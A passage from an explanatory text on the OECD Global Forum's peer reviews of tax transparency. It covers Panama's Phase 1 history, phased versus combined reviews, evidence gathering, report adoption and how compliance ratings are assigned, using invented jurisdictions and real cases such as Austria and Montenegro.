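Panama qualified to leave Phase 1 at its next attempt, because accounting records were now its only element Not in Place. The OECD published the second supplementary report on 30 October 2015, and the forum's table for that month lists six of Panama's elements as In Place. Ownership information and the range of treaty partners still needed improvement. The forum had held Panama in Phase 1 for almost five years, as the OECD's head told G20 finance ministers in April 2016 (OECD (2016)). Under the present rule, Panama would have faced a Non-Compliant rating after two years.

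The same month, journalists began publishing the Panama Papers, a leak from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca that covered some 214,000 offshore entities. In *What the Panama Papers mean for the OECD* (2016), TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, objected that Panama had passed Phase 1 despite falling short on three of ten elements. TUAC said ownership and accounting information were arguably more essential than the rest. It listed Morocco, Romania and the Marshall Islands among other jurisdictions that had received a "green light" despite weaknesses in ownership information.

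Admission to Phase 2 meant that the forum was ready to review Panama's practice, but TUAC treated it as a pass. An element that is Not in Place usually gets the lowest rating in Phase 2. Costa Rica, for example, went through Phase 2 with ownership information Not in Place and was rated Non-Compliant on that element. Still, TUAC had a point about priorities, because the requirements for entering Phase 2 were strict about a tax authority's powers and fairly relaxed about missing records, and people who use shell companies to hide money benefit from both kinds of gap.

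### Why combined reviews became normal and phased reviews returned

Even in the first round, the Global Forum assessed both phases in a combined review for some jurisdictions with a long record of exchanging information, including Argentina, Australia, China and France. Checking the law first made sense for jurisdictions new to information exchange, because they had little practice to examine and often had a good deal of law to write.

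By 2016 almost all members had been through a review and most had considerable experience, so the forum made combined reviews the norm. Assessors in these reviews may reopen any legal question, although they are supposed to concentrate on issues that have had a clear effect in practice. When they judge a weak provision, they can take into account whether it has ever kept a request from being answered.

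Phased reviews came back when the pandemic made it impossible for assessors to travel. In May 2020 the forum postponed the launch of all upcoming reviews by six months. That December it adopted special rules that let a team complete Phase 1 remotely and leave Phase 2 until it could visit.

The other reason was the forum's growth. Many of the newer members had received few requests or none. In 2021 the forum therefore introduced a phased procedure for members with little experience, meaning around ten requests or fewer in three years. Ten is a guide, and the forum also considers how complicated the requests were, how many taxpayers and how much money they involved, and whether the member has sent any requests itself.

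The Steering Group recommends whether to divide a review, and the members decide. According to the OECD handbook, if even one member objects and maintains its objection after hearing the other side, the full review goes ahead as planned. This safeguard would let Norland insist that the forum examine Sandholm's practice straight away if Sandholm had received only four requests and handled Norland's badly.

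Otherwise, Phase 2 starts once the member has enough experience or four years after Phase 1 began, whichever comes first. The Steering Group can bring it forward if the member has closed the gaps in its law or has started to weaken its law.

Guinea, Montserrat and Niue received Phase 1 reports under this procedure in April 2026. The forum found each legal framework to be in place overall, with gaps, and all three had more work to do on beneficial ownership. Guinea also has to ratify treaties that are not yet in force and ensure its officials can fully use their powers to obtain information. Montserrat should lift limits on how partners may use the information it sends them for tax purposes. Niue had only partly fixed problems with trusts and accounting records that reviewers found in 2016. Phase 2 is due to start by the second quarter of 2028 for Guinea and by the second quarter of 2029 for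 the other two.

### What separate phases gain and cost

The main benefit is that a government learns early what is wrong with its law and can change it before the forum rates its practice. It has good reason to, because the rating takes account of how it dealt with the Phase 1 recommendations. Guinea, for instance, has about two years to ratify its treaties.

The first round offers some evidence that this works. The OECD reported in 2014 that, after supplementary and Phase 2 reviews, the share of elements Not in Place had fallen from 13.9% to 2.3%, while the number fully In Place had risen from 163 to 229. Jurisdictions that the forum had blocked requested most of the supplementary reviews after fixing their laws.

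Those figures probably overstate the effect of the gate. Jurisdictions normally asked for reassessment after they had reformed, so those that had done little were less likely to be counted. The G20 was also pressing all of them to change, so nobody can say how many would have rewritten their laws without a separate Phase 1. Still, Panama, which had shown little interest in reform before 2010, repeatedly came back with new legislation.

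Reviewing the law and the practice in separate phases causes delay. Four years may pass between the launch of Phase 1 and the launch of Phase 2, and the second review then takes more time. Gabon and El Salvador had their Phase 1 reports adopted in 2022 and their Phase 2 reports in 2026. El Salvador was rated Largely Compliant, the second-best grade, while Gabon's partners had to wait those four years to learn that it was rated Non-Compliant.

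For Montserrat, the wait is much longer. The forum last reviewed it in 2014 and rated it Largely Compliant. Montserrat has since repealed several of its company laws, passed a new Companies Act in 2023 and required existing companies to register again. If Phase 2 starts in 2029, about 15 years will have passed since reviewers last tested its practice, and they will be testing a largely new system.

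A low number of requests for information can be a symptom of failure. Gabon signed the multilateral convention on tax assistance in 2014 but had not brought it into force by the time of its 2026 review, so 140 potential partners could not send it a request. A procedure that postpones the practice review because requests are few could give a country like that more time. Any member can insist on a full review, but this helps only if some member is interested enough in the jurisdiction to do so.

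Separate phases therefore make the most sense for a jurisdiction like Jordan, where the law itself prevents it from answering requests for information and a review of practice would add little. The case for separate phases is weaker for Montserrat and Niue, which already have much of the law they need, because their partners most need to know whether anyone follows it.

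## Gathering evidence and adopting a report

A combined review, the forum's normal procedure, lasts about a year, according to the OECD's *Schedule of Round 2 peer reviews* (2026). Suppose a combined review of Sandholm starts in April 2027. The reviewers cannot search offices, and they will generally not see the letters Norland and Sandholm have exchanged. They depend on what Sandholm and its partners tell them, and much of their work is comparing the two accounts.

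The procedure comes from the OECD's *Methodology for Round 2 peer reviews and non-member reviews* (2021), which the 2025 handbook reprints. Almost every step has a time limit.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Other members answer a questionnaire about Sandholm | 3 weeks |
| Sandholm answers its own questionnaire | 6 weeks |
| The team visits Sandholm | About 2 to 4 days |
| The secretariat drafts the report | 4 to 6 weeks |
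| The assessors comment | 2 weeks |
| The secretariat revises the draft and sends it to Sandholm | 1 week |
| Sandholm comments | 6 weeks |
| The team finalises the draft | 2 weeks |
| The Peer Review and Monitoring Group considers it before meeting | At least 7 weeks |
| All members of the forum consider the approved report | 3 weeks |

These steps together take roughly eight months. Much of the remaining time presumably goes to arranging the visit and waiting for the next meeting of the Peer Review and Monitoring Group.

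### Choosing the assessors

A team usually consists of two assessors and a member of the secretariat, who coordinates the work. The assessors must be public officials with practical experience of exchanging tax information, and most come from members of the Peer Review and Monitoring Group. The group's chair and vice-chairs decide which jurisdictions will supply assessors for the next six months of reviews, and the rest of the group has four days to comment. A chair or vice-chair takes no part in the decision for a review of their own jurisdiction.

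At least one person on the team should know the kind of legal system under review, such as common law, and another should bring a different perspective. The forum also tries not to take assessors from the jurisdictions that supplied them in the first round, so a team is less likely to judge its own colleagues' findings. Sandholm can object to a particular jurisdiction if it gives reasons, for example that a proposed assessor comes from a neighbouring island that competes for the same company registrations.

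Assessors serve in a personal capacity and must be objective, so their governments should not tell them what to find. But they return to tax authorities that other officials will review in turn, and they may prefer not to set a precedent that could hurt their own country. *The Creeping Futility of the Global Forum's Peer Reviews* (Meinzer 2012), written for the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against tax havens, argued that outside experts without conflicts of interest should take part at every stage. Outsiders would be more independent, but few of them would know from experience how long it should take to get a statement from a bank. A team with one official and one outside expert would have both advantages, but the forum's rules do not allow it.

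### Which years and which laws count

The team judges Sandholm's practice over three years. If the review starts in April 2027, the period runs from the start of 2024 to the end of 2026, so Sandholm cannot improve its record by answering every letter promptly once the review has begun. The forum can extend the period backwards if political turmoil, a natural disaster or an epidemic kept officials from working normally for much of it.

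Sandholm would know about the review well in advance, though. The schedule published in February 2026 already lists reviews that will start in 2029. A government could hire extra staff for the three years the review covers and let them go afterwards. Its partners would at least get better answers during those years. The forum now monitors members after their reviews, partly to catch any decline that follows.

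The deadline for new laws is later. A law counts if it is in force on the cut-off date, which is the day the draft report first goes to the Peer Review and Monitoring Group for written comments. On the standard timetable, this is roughly six months after the first questionnaire goes out. The rule stops a government from getting credit for a bill that its parliament may never pass. But Sandholm could still bring a new companies act into force a week before the cut-off date, and the team would have to assess the text without any evidence that people obey it. If the act came into force after the cut-off date, the report could mention it as a recent development, but the act could not affect the findings.

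### The two questionnaires

The first evidence comes from other tax authorities. Before the review begins, the secretariat sends a questionnaire to every forum member. Members report how active their relationship with Sandholm is, what kinds of information they request, how long Sandholm takes to answer and how good the answers are. They describe both good experiences and difficulties, and assess the requests Sandholm has sent them.

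Without these answers, the team would mostly be checking what Sandholm says about itself. If ten authorities all waited a year for bank records, Sandholm can't plausibly blame the delay on how Norland drafted its requests.

The answers go to Sandholm as well as to the team, because Sandholm cannot explain a delay without knowing what the complaint is about. However, a small country that needs Sandholm's help in a large pending case may hesitate to complain if Sandholm will know who complained. A partner identified in the draft report can ask the team to conceal its identity from the Peer Review and Monitoring Group and the public, but not from Sandholm.

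Partners that exchange information with Sandholm have an "increased responsibility" to answer, but they face no penalty if they don't. In the forum's separate monitoring of jurisdictions after their reviews, 53 members, less than a third of the membership, provided input, according to the OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard on Transparency* (2026). An authority that gave up writing to Sandholm years ago also has no recent requests to report on, so a very unhelpful jurisdiction may attract few complaints.

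The team turns the complaints into questions and sends them to Sandholm along with a standard questionnaire. Sandholm has six weeks to describe its laws and procedures, provide figures on how long it took to answer requests, and supply copies of the laws and guidelines, normally in English or French. This is a lot of work for a competent authority with one overworked official, who still has to handle foreign requests.

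The team also reads other organisations' findings to avoid duplicating work. If the FATF published an assessment of Sandholm within the 12 months around the start of the review, the team may take its conclusions on beneficial ownership into account, as long as the facts have not changed much.

### The site visit

Every member agrees to accept a visit of about two to four days, or longer if necessary. The team spends most of this time with the competent authority and the agencies it works with. It may also meet regulators, firms that manage companies for clients, and professional bodies such as the bar association. In exceptional cases the team can skip the visit, but only if Sandholm agrees and no member of the Peer Review and Monitoring Group objects to the proposal within a week.

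Face-to-face meetings let the assessors follow up on written answers. If Sandholm reports that its company registrar carries out 200 inspections a year, the assessors can ask the registrar how it chooses the companies, what its inspectors look at and how many fines it has imposed. According to the OECD handbook, a visit also draws the attention of senior politicians and officials to any weaknesses.

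Sandholm has much control over the programme. It agrees the agenda with the team, finalises it at least a week ahead and draws up the list of participants, although it should follow the team's proposals as far as it can. The methodology provides for meetings but not unannounced inspections, so the assessors cannot walk into the law firm that holds Larkfield's shares and ask to see its files.

If the team cannot meet a body that is directly involved in keeping or supplying information, it may be unable to conclude that Sandholm meets the standard. This makes it risky for a government to keep a weak regulator away from the assessors, but the safeguard is only partial because coaching the regulator before the interview is much less risky.

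### When two accounts of a request conflict

Suppose Norland complains that it waited eleven months for Larkfield's bank statements. Sandholm replies that Norland's letter did not state a tax purpose, that Sandholm asked for clarification within weeks, and that Norland took eight months to respond. Reading the letters would settle the dispute, but the forum does not generally expect assessors to have access to them because they contain a taxpayer's name and financial details.

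Instead, Sandholm tells the team in detail what happened without identifying the builder. The team checks this account with Norland and tries to get the two authorities to agree on the facts. Norland might discover that Sandholm's query went to an official who had left. The handbook treats this contact as useful in itself, because the two offices may solve the problem while discussing it.

If they still disagree, the team may ask for a copy of the request or the answer with all the confidential information blacked out. The laws of both countries must permit this, and both authorities must agree on what to black out. Either authority may also consider the whole letter confidential. The missing copy then does not affect Sandholm's assessment, but both authorities are still responsible for giving the Peer Review and Monitoring Group a clear account of the facts.

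This is fair to a government whose law actually forbids disclosure. But it also means Sandholm loses nothing by withholding a letter that would prove Norland right. The forum is stricter about missing evidence in other cases, as when it lowered Gabon's ratings.

Comparing the two authorities' reports also cannot reveal something that neither authority knows. Norland might receive the statements for one of Larkfield's bank accounts and be satisfied, unaware that Larkfield had a second account that the bank did not mention. Both authorities would then report a successful exchange. The original letters would not reveal the omission either, because the evidence would be in the bank's records. Partners' reports are therefore good evidence about delays and refusals, which a partner is bound to notice, but weaker evidence that the answers were complete.

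### Drafting and the two readings

The secretariat writes the first draft and compares its findings with earlier reports, so that a gap in Sandholm's law leads to the same finding as a similar gap elsewhere. The assessors comment on the draft and should make their own comparisons with earlier reports as far as they can. Sandholm then has six weeks to suggest corrections or clarifications, but not to rewrite the draft, and the team decides which changes to accept.

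The draft goes to the Peer Review and Monitoring Group at least seven weeks before its meeting. Members have four weeks to comment, and the team has two weeks to revise it. At least a week before the meeting, members receive the revised draft with a table of all the comments and the team's replies.

If Sandholm accepts the draft and no member makes a substantial comment, the group can approve it in writing without discussing it at a meeting. This leaves more time for disputed reports. But a lenient report can also pass without debate if Sandholm is happy with it and nobody else reads it closely.

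A disputed report gets two readings at the same meeting. In the first reading, the team explains its proposed rating for each of the ten elements in turn. Sandholm responds, and the other members ask questions. These members should generally raise only points they have already made in writing, so that Sandholm does not have to answer a new accusation on the spot. If the group does not approve the draft, the team revises it in consultation with Sandholm and presents the changes in the second reading.

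If Sandholm belongs to the group, it attends this discussion only as the jurisdiction under review and takes no part in the decision. The group has 30 of the forum's 174 members, so without this rule a jurisdiction would help decide on its own report in about one case in six. The exclusion applies only within the group, and Sandholm can object when the whole forum considers the report.

### The rule against a single veto

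The group approves reports by consensus, which here means that no one jurisdiction can block approval. If one objection were enough, Sandholm would need only one friendly government to object until the team raised Sandholm's rating. The methodology does not specify what happens if two governments object, but its wording suggests that together they could prevent a consensus.

When the group cannot agree, the team revises the draft, and the group discusses only the points still in dispute at its next meeting. If the group still cannot agree, the report goes to the Steering Group, which puts it on the agenda of the forum's next plenary.

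A report approved by the Peer Review and Monitoring Group goes to all members of the forum within a week. If no member objects within three weeks, the report counts as adopted, and the secretariat publishes it on the forum's website. Publication can follow approval within two months. The group approved eight reports in March 2026, and the forum published them on 29 April, according to the OECD's *Global Forum releases new peer reviews on transparency and exchange of information* (2026).

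If a member objects, the Steering Group either returns the report to the Peer Review and Monitoring Group or puts it before the plenary. A single jurisdiction cannot prevent adoption or publication at this stage either, but it can delay them. The plenary meets once a year, so an objection in January could keep a report unpublished until nearly the end of the year.

Sandholm may add an annex with its response, for example to describe a law it passed after the cut-off date. The annex does not represent the forum's views, and readers have to judge whether the promises in it are credible.

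If the members fail to adopt a report, the forum publishes an explanation that identifies the disputed issues and names the jurisdictions that objected. A government that wants to protect an ally therefore has to do so publicly. But the draft stays confidential, so the public might learn that two governments objected to the findings on bank secrecy without learning what the findings were.

### Uncooperative jurisdictions and non-members

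A jurisdiction under review commits to meeting the deadlines and answering fully and accurately. If Sandholm answers the questionnaire late or too vaguely, the chair of the Peer Review and Monitoring Group may write to the responsible minister, and the group may postpone the review. Postponement is an odd response because the government may simply want more time. However, if Sandholm's late comments prevent the group from discussing the report on it, the group can consider publicly naming Sandholm.

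The forum also reviews certain non-members so that they cannot win business by offering secrecy. A government therefore cannot count on avoiding a review by staying out of the forum. Any member can suggest a non-member for review, and the forum as a whole must approve each review.

The forum first tells the non-member that it may join if it commits to the standard, accepts a review and pays the membership fee. If the non-member declines, it can still take part in its review much as a member would, but it has no say in adopting the report. If it refuses to take part, the team uses the best information it can find.

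Nicaragua did not take part in its review, which began in 2022, so the assessors relied mainly on public material. The forum rated Nicaragua Non-Compliant. The main problem was bank secrecy, which also affected its only information exchange agreement, a convention among Central American tax and customs authorities, according to the OECD's *Global Forum publishes seven new peer review reports*. Assessors can find a bank secrecy law without a government's help, but if Nicaragua's laws had been sound, the assessors would have struggled to find out whether officials applied them.

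The schedule marks only one other country, Micronesia, as a non-member relevant to the forum's work. (The forum is also reviewing New Caledonia, a French territory, at France's request.) The OECD reported that the forum rated Micronesia Largely Compliant in 2019, although the country had tried and failed to conclude an agreement for exchanging tax information and had never received a request. Assessors could examine its laws and how well it applied them at home, but no partner had experience of exchanging information with it.

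### Who pays

The forum's budget covers the secretariat's travel, while governments that supply assessors pay for the assessors' travel. Each member of the Peer Review and Monitoring Group should expect to supply assessors for up to six to eight reviews in the second round, depending on its size. A jurisdiction under review pays to translate its laws, host the visit, provide interpreters and send delegates to defend its record.

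This keeps the forum's costs down, but it favours members with staff to spare. A tax authority with one official for foreign requests can hardly lend that person to review another member. Larger and richer administrations therefore probably supply more than their share of assessors and so have more influence over how the forum interprets the standard.

Meinzer argued that reviews imposed costs on developing countries without any clear benefit. Reviewers test whether a country can supply information about foreign investors, and he doubted that many Europeans or North Americans evaded tax through bank accounts in developing countries. Some developing countries do receive requests. The OECD reported in April 2026 that Cambodia, which started exchanging information in 2019, now receives a sizeable number. But answering them mainly helps other countries collect their taxes. Cambodia benefits only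 if it also sends requests or uses better company records at home.

### Business and civil society

Companies and campaign groups can look up the review schedule and send in information, but they take no part in the formal evaluation or its discussions. The forum excludes them because it considers peer review a process between governments, in which a report reflects the views of the jurisdiction's peers. Questionnaires and drafts are confidential unless those involved consent to their release. The forum holds that confidentiality makes officials more frank with each other, which is plausible when a country has to criticise a partner whose help it needs.

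Meinzer compared this unfavourably with the World Bank, the IMF and the United Nations, which involved civil society in their processes. He wrote that the reviews looked to outsiders like "chaps talking with chaps". He also complained that the forum published no comprehensive statistics on the amount and types of information countries exchanged, so outsiders could not tell whether the exercise was more than window-dressing.

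The exclusion also deprives the assessors of evidence. A former employee of the law firm that holds Larkfield's shares might know that the firm updates its ownership records only when an inspection is coming. Sandholm's officials may not know this, and Norland's almost certainly don't. The former employee can write to the secretariat, but the methodology does not require the team to investigate the tip or reply.

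## How compliance ratings are assigned

A review of Sandholm ends in eleven ratings, one for each of the ten elements and one for the jurisdiction as a whole. Most readers will probably look at the overall rating first, so it matters how the reviewers reach it from statutes, interviews and complaints. The OECD handbook has rules for this, but it also calls choosing a rating one of the "most important and difficult jobs" in the process.

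### The four ratings

Reviewers rate an element by whether they find a material deficiency, meaning a gap in a core aspect of the element, and by how badly that gap affects the exchange of information. The example findings below are invented, and all concern element B.1, the power to obtain information.

| Rating | Effect of the deficiency on exchange | Possible finding in Sandholm |
|---|---|---|
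| Compliant | No material deficiency | Officials can get records from every bank, trustee and company, and do so when partners ask |
| Largely Compliant | Limited | Officials have no power over one rare type of trustee, which no request has yet involved |
| Partially Compliant | Significant | Officials need a court order for bank records, and many orders take more than a year |
| Non-Compliant | Fundamental | Officials cannot obtain bank records for a foreign request |

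Reviewers count the harm a deficiency is likely to do as well as the harm it has already done, so Sandholm could get a poor rating even if it has never failed a partner. In the first round, for example, laws that allowed no exception to the duty to notify taxpayers led to Partially Compliant ratings on B.2. The forum reasoned that such an exception was the main point of the element, so a jurisdiction without one could hardly be "largely" compliant. A prediction of harm must still rest on the facts of the case and the scope of the gap. The mere possibility that somebody might hide money in a kind of foundation that hardly anyone in Sandholm uses is not enough.

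An element can be rated Compliant despite small gaps if its core is intact, although reviewers should consider whether several gaps together amount to something more serious.

Choosing between Largely Compliant and Partially Compliant is harder, according to the handbook. A deficiency is too serious for Largely Compliant if it covers a large part of the element's key aspects or has already had a significant effect on exchange. Reviewers can disagree about what counts as "large" or "significant". Their choice determines whether the rating is a pass, because the OECD's *Tax Transparency 2016* (2016) and similar reports group the top two ratings together as satisfactory.

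### Weighing delays and complaints

Reviewers rate C.5, which covers the quality and speed of requests and answers, entirely on practice. When they look at Sandholm's average response time, they have to take the complexity of the requests into account, because officials can confirm an address much faster than they can explain how a multinational company sets the prices its subsidiaries charge each other.

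A complex request often involves information that is not routinely available, and officials may have to carry out an audit to get it. Norland's request for Larkfield's account statements is routine by this test, even though Sandholm's officials must use their legal powers to make the bank produce them. Sandholm could not excuse a long delay by calling the request complex.

According to the OECD note on assessment criteria, a jurisdiction should not be marked down just for keeping its figures in an unusual form. Reviewers may mark it down if it has no figures at all. The figures remain confidential unless the jurisdiction agrees to release them, so outsiders cannot always check a rating against them.

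Reviewers also have to decide which element a delay belongs to. If Sandholm's bank took eight months to hand over the statements, the problem falls under B.1. If the competent authority then held them for another three months, that is a separate problem under C.5. But if the bank caused the whole delay, reviewers should not lower the C.5 rating, so that one practical failure does not lower two ratings. A gap in the law on access powers, however, still counts under both B.1 and C.1.

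Reviewers should take particular care with a complaint from a single partner, because it may concern an isolated mistake or reveal a general problem. If that partner exchanges more with Sandholm than any other does, reviewers should compare the complaint with the rest of the exchanges between the two authorities. A single lost letter is probably an accident if they exchanged two hundred, but it is harder to judge if they exchanged only two.

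Reviewers normally count only requests about direct taxes, such as income tax, so a late answer about sales tax would not affect Sandholm's rating. When an authority has had few other requests, though, reviewers have sometimes looked at its sales tax requests to see whether it could handle them.

### Recommendations in the box and in the text

Reviewers make a recommendation for each deficiency they find and describe the problem behind it, which the forum calls the underlying factor. In the handbook's example, a jurisdiction requires records on trusts and partnerships only in certain circumstances, and reviewers recommend that it require them in all relevant cases. A recommendation should be precise enough for the government to know when it has solved the problem, but should not ask for more than is needed to fix the deficiency. Reviewers do not tell the government which law to amend, because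 it has the sovereign right to choose its method.

An in-box recommendation appears beside the determination and the rating, in a box with one part for the law and another for practice. An in-text recommendation appears only in the body of the report and in an annex. Reviewers use it for problems that have had at most a negligible effect and are unlikely to have a greater one under current circumstances, but might if those circumstances change. If Sandholm's rules on ownership records omit an old kind of partnership of which only three remain, an in-text recommendation would probably be enough. It would also serve as a reminder of the gap in case company-formation agents start selling such partnerships.

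Where a recommendation appears in the report can decide a rating. An element that is In Place should generally be rated Compliant if there is no in-box recommendation about practice. A government that accepts a criticism of its practice therefore still has a reason to argue that the criticism belongs in the text rather than in the box.

In-box recommendations are also easier to follow up. The OECD's *Presentation of individual jurisdiction reports* (2025) explains that the monitoring reports deal with them one at a time and label each with its element and the word "framework" or "practice". If Sandholm has ignored a recommendation since its last review, the new reviewers must consider how much this should affect the rating, based on the scope of the gap and the trouble it has caused.

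By December 2025 the forum had issued more than 1,600 recommendations in the second round, according to Regfollower, an average of more than ten for each of the 151 jurisdictions it had fully or partly reviewed. Since 88% of the jurisdictions with a rating were Compliant or Largely Compliant, a jurisdiction can evidently get a good rating even when reviewers find several things to correct.

### How a determination limits the rating

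The determination from the legal review restricts the ratings available for an element.

| Determination | Usual rating | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| In Place | Compliant | Lower if there are in-box recommendations about practice, depending on how serious they are |
| Needs Improvement | Largely Compliant at best | Non-Compliant only if there are also major gaps in practice |
| Not in Place | Non-Compliant | Partially Compliant if there is positive evidence of effective exchange despite the law |

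An element determined to be Needs Improvement cannot be rated Compliant, because the definitions rule out that rating when the law has a material deficiency, even if every request so far has succeeded.

The forum has made at least one exception to this limit. The element tables in the OECD's *Tax Transparency 2013* (2013) show that the forum found the Philippines' range of treaty partners needed improvement but still rated the country Compliant on that element.

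The exception for Not in Place is narrow. Suppose Sandholm's officials have no power to demand bank records, but the banks have always handed them over voluntarily. Reviewers could consider a rating of Partially Compliant if Sandholm's partners confirmed that they received the records. A lack of complaints would not be enough, because the rule requires positive evidence that exchange is working.

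Good laws are necessary for a good rating but do not guarantee one. In 2013 the forum found that the Seychelles' rules on ownership and accounting records were In Place, but rated the country Non-Compliant on both elements. Cyprus had the same combination for accounting records and access powers.

### Laws that nobody has tested

If Sandholm brought a new companies act into force shortly before the cut-off date for its review, the assessors would normally recommend that it monitor how the act works. If the act is important for exchanging tax information, they would usually rate the element Largely Compliant, even though nobody has found a problem with the act.

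An amendment to an existing law may not cause the same doubt. If Sandholm extended its well-tested rules for ordinary companies to limited partnerships, and the same registrar enforced them in the same way, the reviewers could be satisfied without waiting.

The other common reason for a monitoring recommendation is a shortage of requests. A competent authority that has answered only a few requests has not shown that it could handle many. In Tanzania's 2026 report, for example, a small treaty network has limited the country's experience, and reviewers want it to monitor its staffing and procedures as the network grows.

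The handbook suggests that a jurisdiction monitor for around 12 to 18 months and support the result with figures where possible. But Sandholm cannot make other countries send it requests. If requests remain rare, reviewers may conclude that demand is low, judge the authority by what it is likely to need, and rate it Compliant. They can then move the reminder to monitor the situation to the text of the report.

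This is reasonable for an island that few foreign taxpayers use, but riskier if partners have stopped sending requests because they don't expect useful answers. It also means that a Largely Compliant rating can reflect either a known weakness with a limited effect or a system that may work well but has handled few requests, and readers can tell which only from the recommendations.

### Precedent

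Reviewers would undermine the ratings if they gave Sandholm and Germany different grades for the same gap. The forum had no earlier ratings to compare its first ones with, so it waited until it had reviewed the practice of 50 jurisdictions, which varied in size, level of development and experience. A team of experts considered all 50 reports together and proposed the ratings, which the Peer Review Group approved and the forum adopted in Jakarta in November 2013.

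In the second round, the secretariat planned for the group to compare a varied batch of reports, ideally at least 10 to 14, before it settled the first ratings. Waiting for another 50 reports would have been impractical, and most of the standard was familiar by then. The first batch of results covered ten jurisdictions, according to the tax policy site Austaxpolicy.

The 2016 terms of reference applied to the whole three-year review period, even to years before they existed. Only group requests had a special transitional rule. A jurisdiction that had failed to meet a new requirement in a small share of early cases could still be rated Compliant if it had since changed its law and taken steps to make the change work.

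When assessors find a similar case in an earlier report, they have to consider whether to give the same rating or whether something in the new case justifies a different one. This makes ratings more predictable, but it can also spread a mistake. If the forum was once too lenient about nominee shareholders, the next jurisdiction with the same gap can ask for the same treatment. The handbook leaves some room to correct this, since it recognises that issues that drew little attention in the past may cause more concern later.

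### From ten ratings to one

The overall rating uses the same four grades. The forum developed some guidance for assigning it during the first round of reviews and has kept that guidance for the second.

| Ratings of the elements | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| All ten Compliant | Compliant |
| One or more Non-Compliant | Expected to be lower than Compliant |
| Two or more Largely Compliant | Generally no higher than Largely Compliant |
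| Three or more Partially Compliant | Generally no higher than Partially Compliant |

A jurisdiction can therefore be Compliant overall with one element that is only Largely Compliant. Canada was in that position in 2013 because of its ownership rules. RegFollower (2024) reported that the forum rated Azerbaijan Compliant in 2024 despite new gaps in its rules on beneficial owners and nominees. The same rating method may explain that result, since the gaps would not have prevented the top overall rating if they made only the ownership element Largely Compliant.

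The guidance mostly sets upper limits. It does not specify how many Non-Compliant elements make a jurisdiction Non-Compliant overall, and it allows a wide range of results within Largely Compliant. In 2013 The Bahamas received that rating with eight elements rated Compliant and two rated Largely Compliant. Jamaica received it with three rated Compliant, six Largely Compliant and one Partially Compliant.

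The limit for three Partially Compliant elements can have a large effect. Suppose the forum reviews Sandholm and Westholm, an invented neighbour with nearly the same laws.

| Element | Sandholm | Westholm |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 Ownership | Partially Compliant | Partially Compliant |
| A.2 Accounts | Largely Compliant | Largely Compliant |
| A.3 Bank records | Compliant | Compliant |
| B.1 Access powers | Compliant | Compliant |
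| B.2 Rights of those involved | Partially Compliant | Partially Compliant |
| C.1 Content of agreements | Compliant | Compliant |
| C.2 Range of partners | Compliant | Compliant |
| C.3 Confidentiality | Compliant | Compliant |
| C.4 Professional secrets | Compliant | Compliant |
| C.5 Quality and speed | Largely Compliant | Partially Compliant |
| **Usual upper limit** | **Largely Compliant** | **Partially Compliant** |

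Both jurisdictions have incomplete records of beneficial owners, and neither allows exceptions to notifying taxpayers. They differ only in how quickly they answer requests: Sandholm is late with some difficult cases, while Westholm is often late with routine ones. Sandholm can still be rated Largely Compliant overall despite two Partially Compliant elements. Hong Kong had the same number of elements at each grade in 2013, and the forum rated it Largely Compliant.

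Westholm's slower answers give it a third Partially Compliant element, which would normally make its overall rating unsatisfactory. The reviewers might have hesitated for a long time over C.5, but the overall ratings of these two very similar systems differ by a whole grade.

The Peer Review and Monitoring Group does not have to follow the count, however. The handbook warns against assigning ratings mechanically and asks reviewers to consider how important each element is and how the deficiencies affect exchange as a whole. If nearly every request to Sandholm is about who owns a company, its weakness on A.1 affects most of its exchanges, and the group could rate it Partially Compliant despite the count. The group could also rate Westholm Largely Compliant if it had good reasons to think that the three weaknesses had little combined effect. It would then have to explain convincingly why it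 was treating Westholm differently from earlier cases with three such elements, or other governments might suspect that Westholm had lobbied harder.

### Austria in 2013 and Montenegro in 2024

Austria's first ratings are a good example of a mixed result. The forum adopted them in 2013 under the original terms of reference.

| Element | Determination | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 Ownership | Not in Place | Non-Compliant |
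| A.2 Accounts | In Place | Compliant |
| A.3 Bank records | In Place | Compliant |
| B.1 Access powers | Needs Improvement | Partially Compliant |
| B.2 Rights of those involved | Needs Improvement | Partially Compliant |
| C.1 Content of agreements | Needs Improvement | Partially Compliant |
| C.2 Range of partners | Needs Improvement | Largely Compliant |
| C.3 Confidentiality | In Place | Largely Compliant |
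| C.4 Professional secrets | In Place | Compliant |
| C.5 Speed of answers | None | Compliant |
| **Overall** | | **Partially Compliant** |

The ownership rules were Not in Place and were rated Non-Compliant, as is usual for that finding. Four elements needed improvement, so none of them could be rated Compliant. The forum rated one of the four Largely Compliant, the best rating still available, and the other three lower. Confidentiality was rated one grade below Compliant although the law was In Place, so the problem must have been in how the law was applied.

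Austria had three elements rated Partially Compliant, so its overall rating could not normally be higher than Partially Compliant. Two of the three were B.1 and C.1, which overlap. If the same legal gap caused both ratings, it counted twice towards the limit of three.

The count was not enough to decide whether Austria should be Partially Compliant or Non-Compliant. Austria had four Compliant elements, but the Seychelles had five that year and was Non-Compliant overall, so the number of Compliant elements does not explain Austria's better rating either. The Seychelles was Non-Compliant on both ownership and accounting records, and without those records a tax authority cannot do much with prompt answers and sound treaties. Austria was Non-Compliant only on ownership. The forum presumably gave weight to this difference, as the guidance on the relative importance of elements suggests.

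Montenegro was also rated Partially Compliant in 2024, but the findings were different. According to RegFollower, the country's public registers made information on legal owners available, it had a wide network of partners, and it had responded effectively to nearly all the requests it received.

Montenegro's main problems were in its records. It had a national register of beneficial owners, but the register was still incomplete and supervision was too weak. Reviewers also found problems with the availability of accounting records and how quickly officials could get them. They recommended stronger enforcement, especially against companies that did not file their tax reports. They had smaller concerns about how the authority organised its work and kept information confidential.

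As the rules require, this rating takes into account the risk that a partner's next request will concern one of the companies that kept no accounts. The rating might seem harsh to a partner that had received everything it asked for, but its past requests may not have concerned those companies.

The forum rated Bosnia and Herzegovina Largely Compliant in the same batch, although the published summary of its report is much like Montenegro's. It describes missing accounting information for companies that had long neglected their tax obligations, weaknesses in the rules on beneficial owners, and gaps in confidentiality. The reviewers must have considered Montenegro's problems more serious or more widespread. They may well be right, but a reader cannot reconstruct that judgement of degree from a list of findings.

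### How jurisdictions have scored

Most jurisdictions have received one of the top two ratings since the forum began to assign them.

| Date | Jurisdictions rated | Compliant or Largely Compliant | Partially Compliant | Non-Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 50 | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| End of first round, 2016 | 116 | 85% | 10% | 4% |
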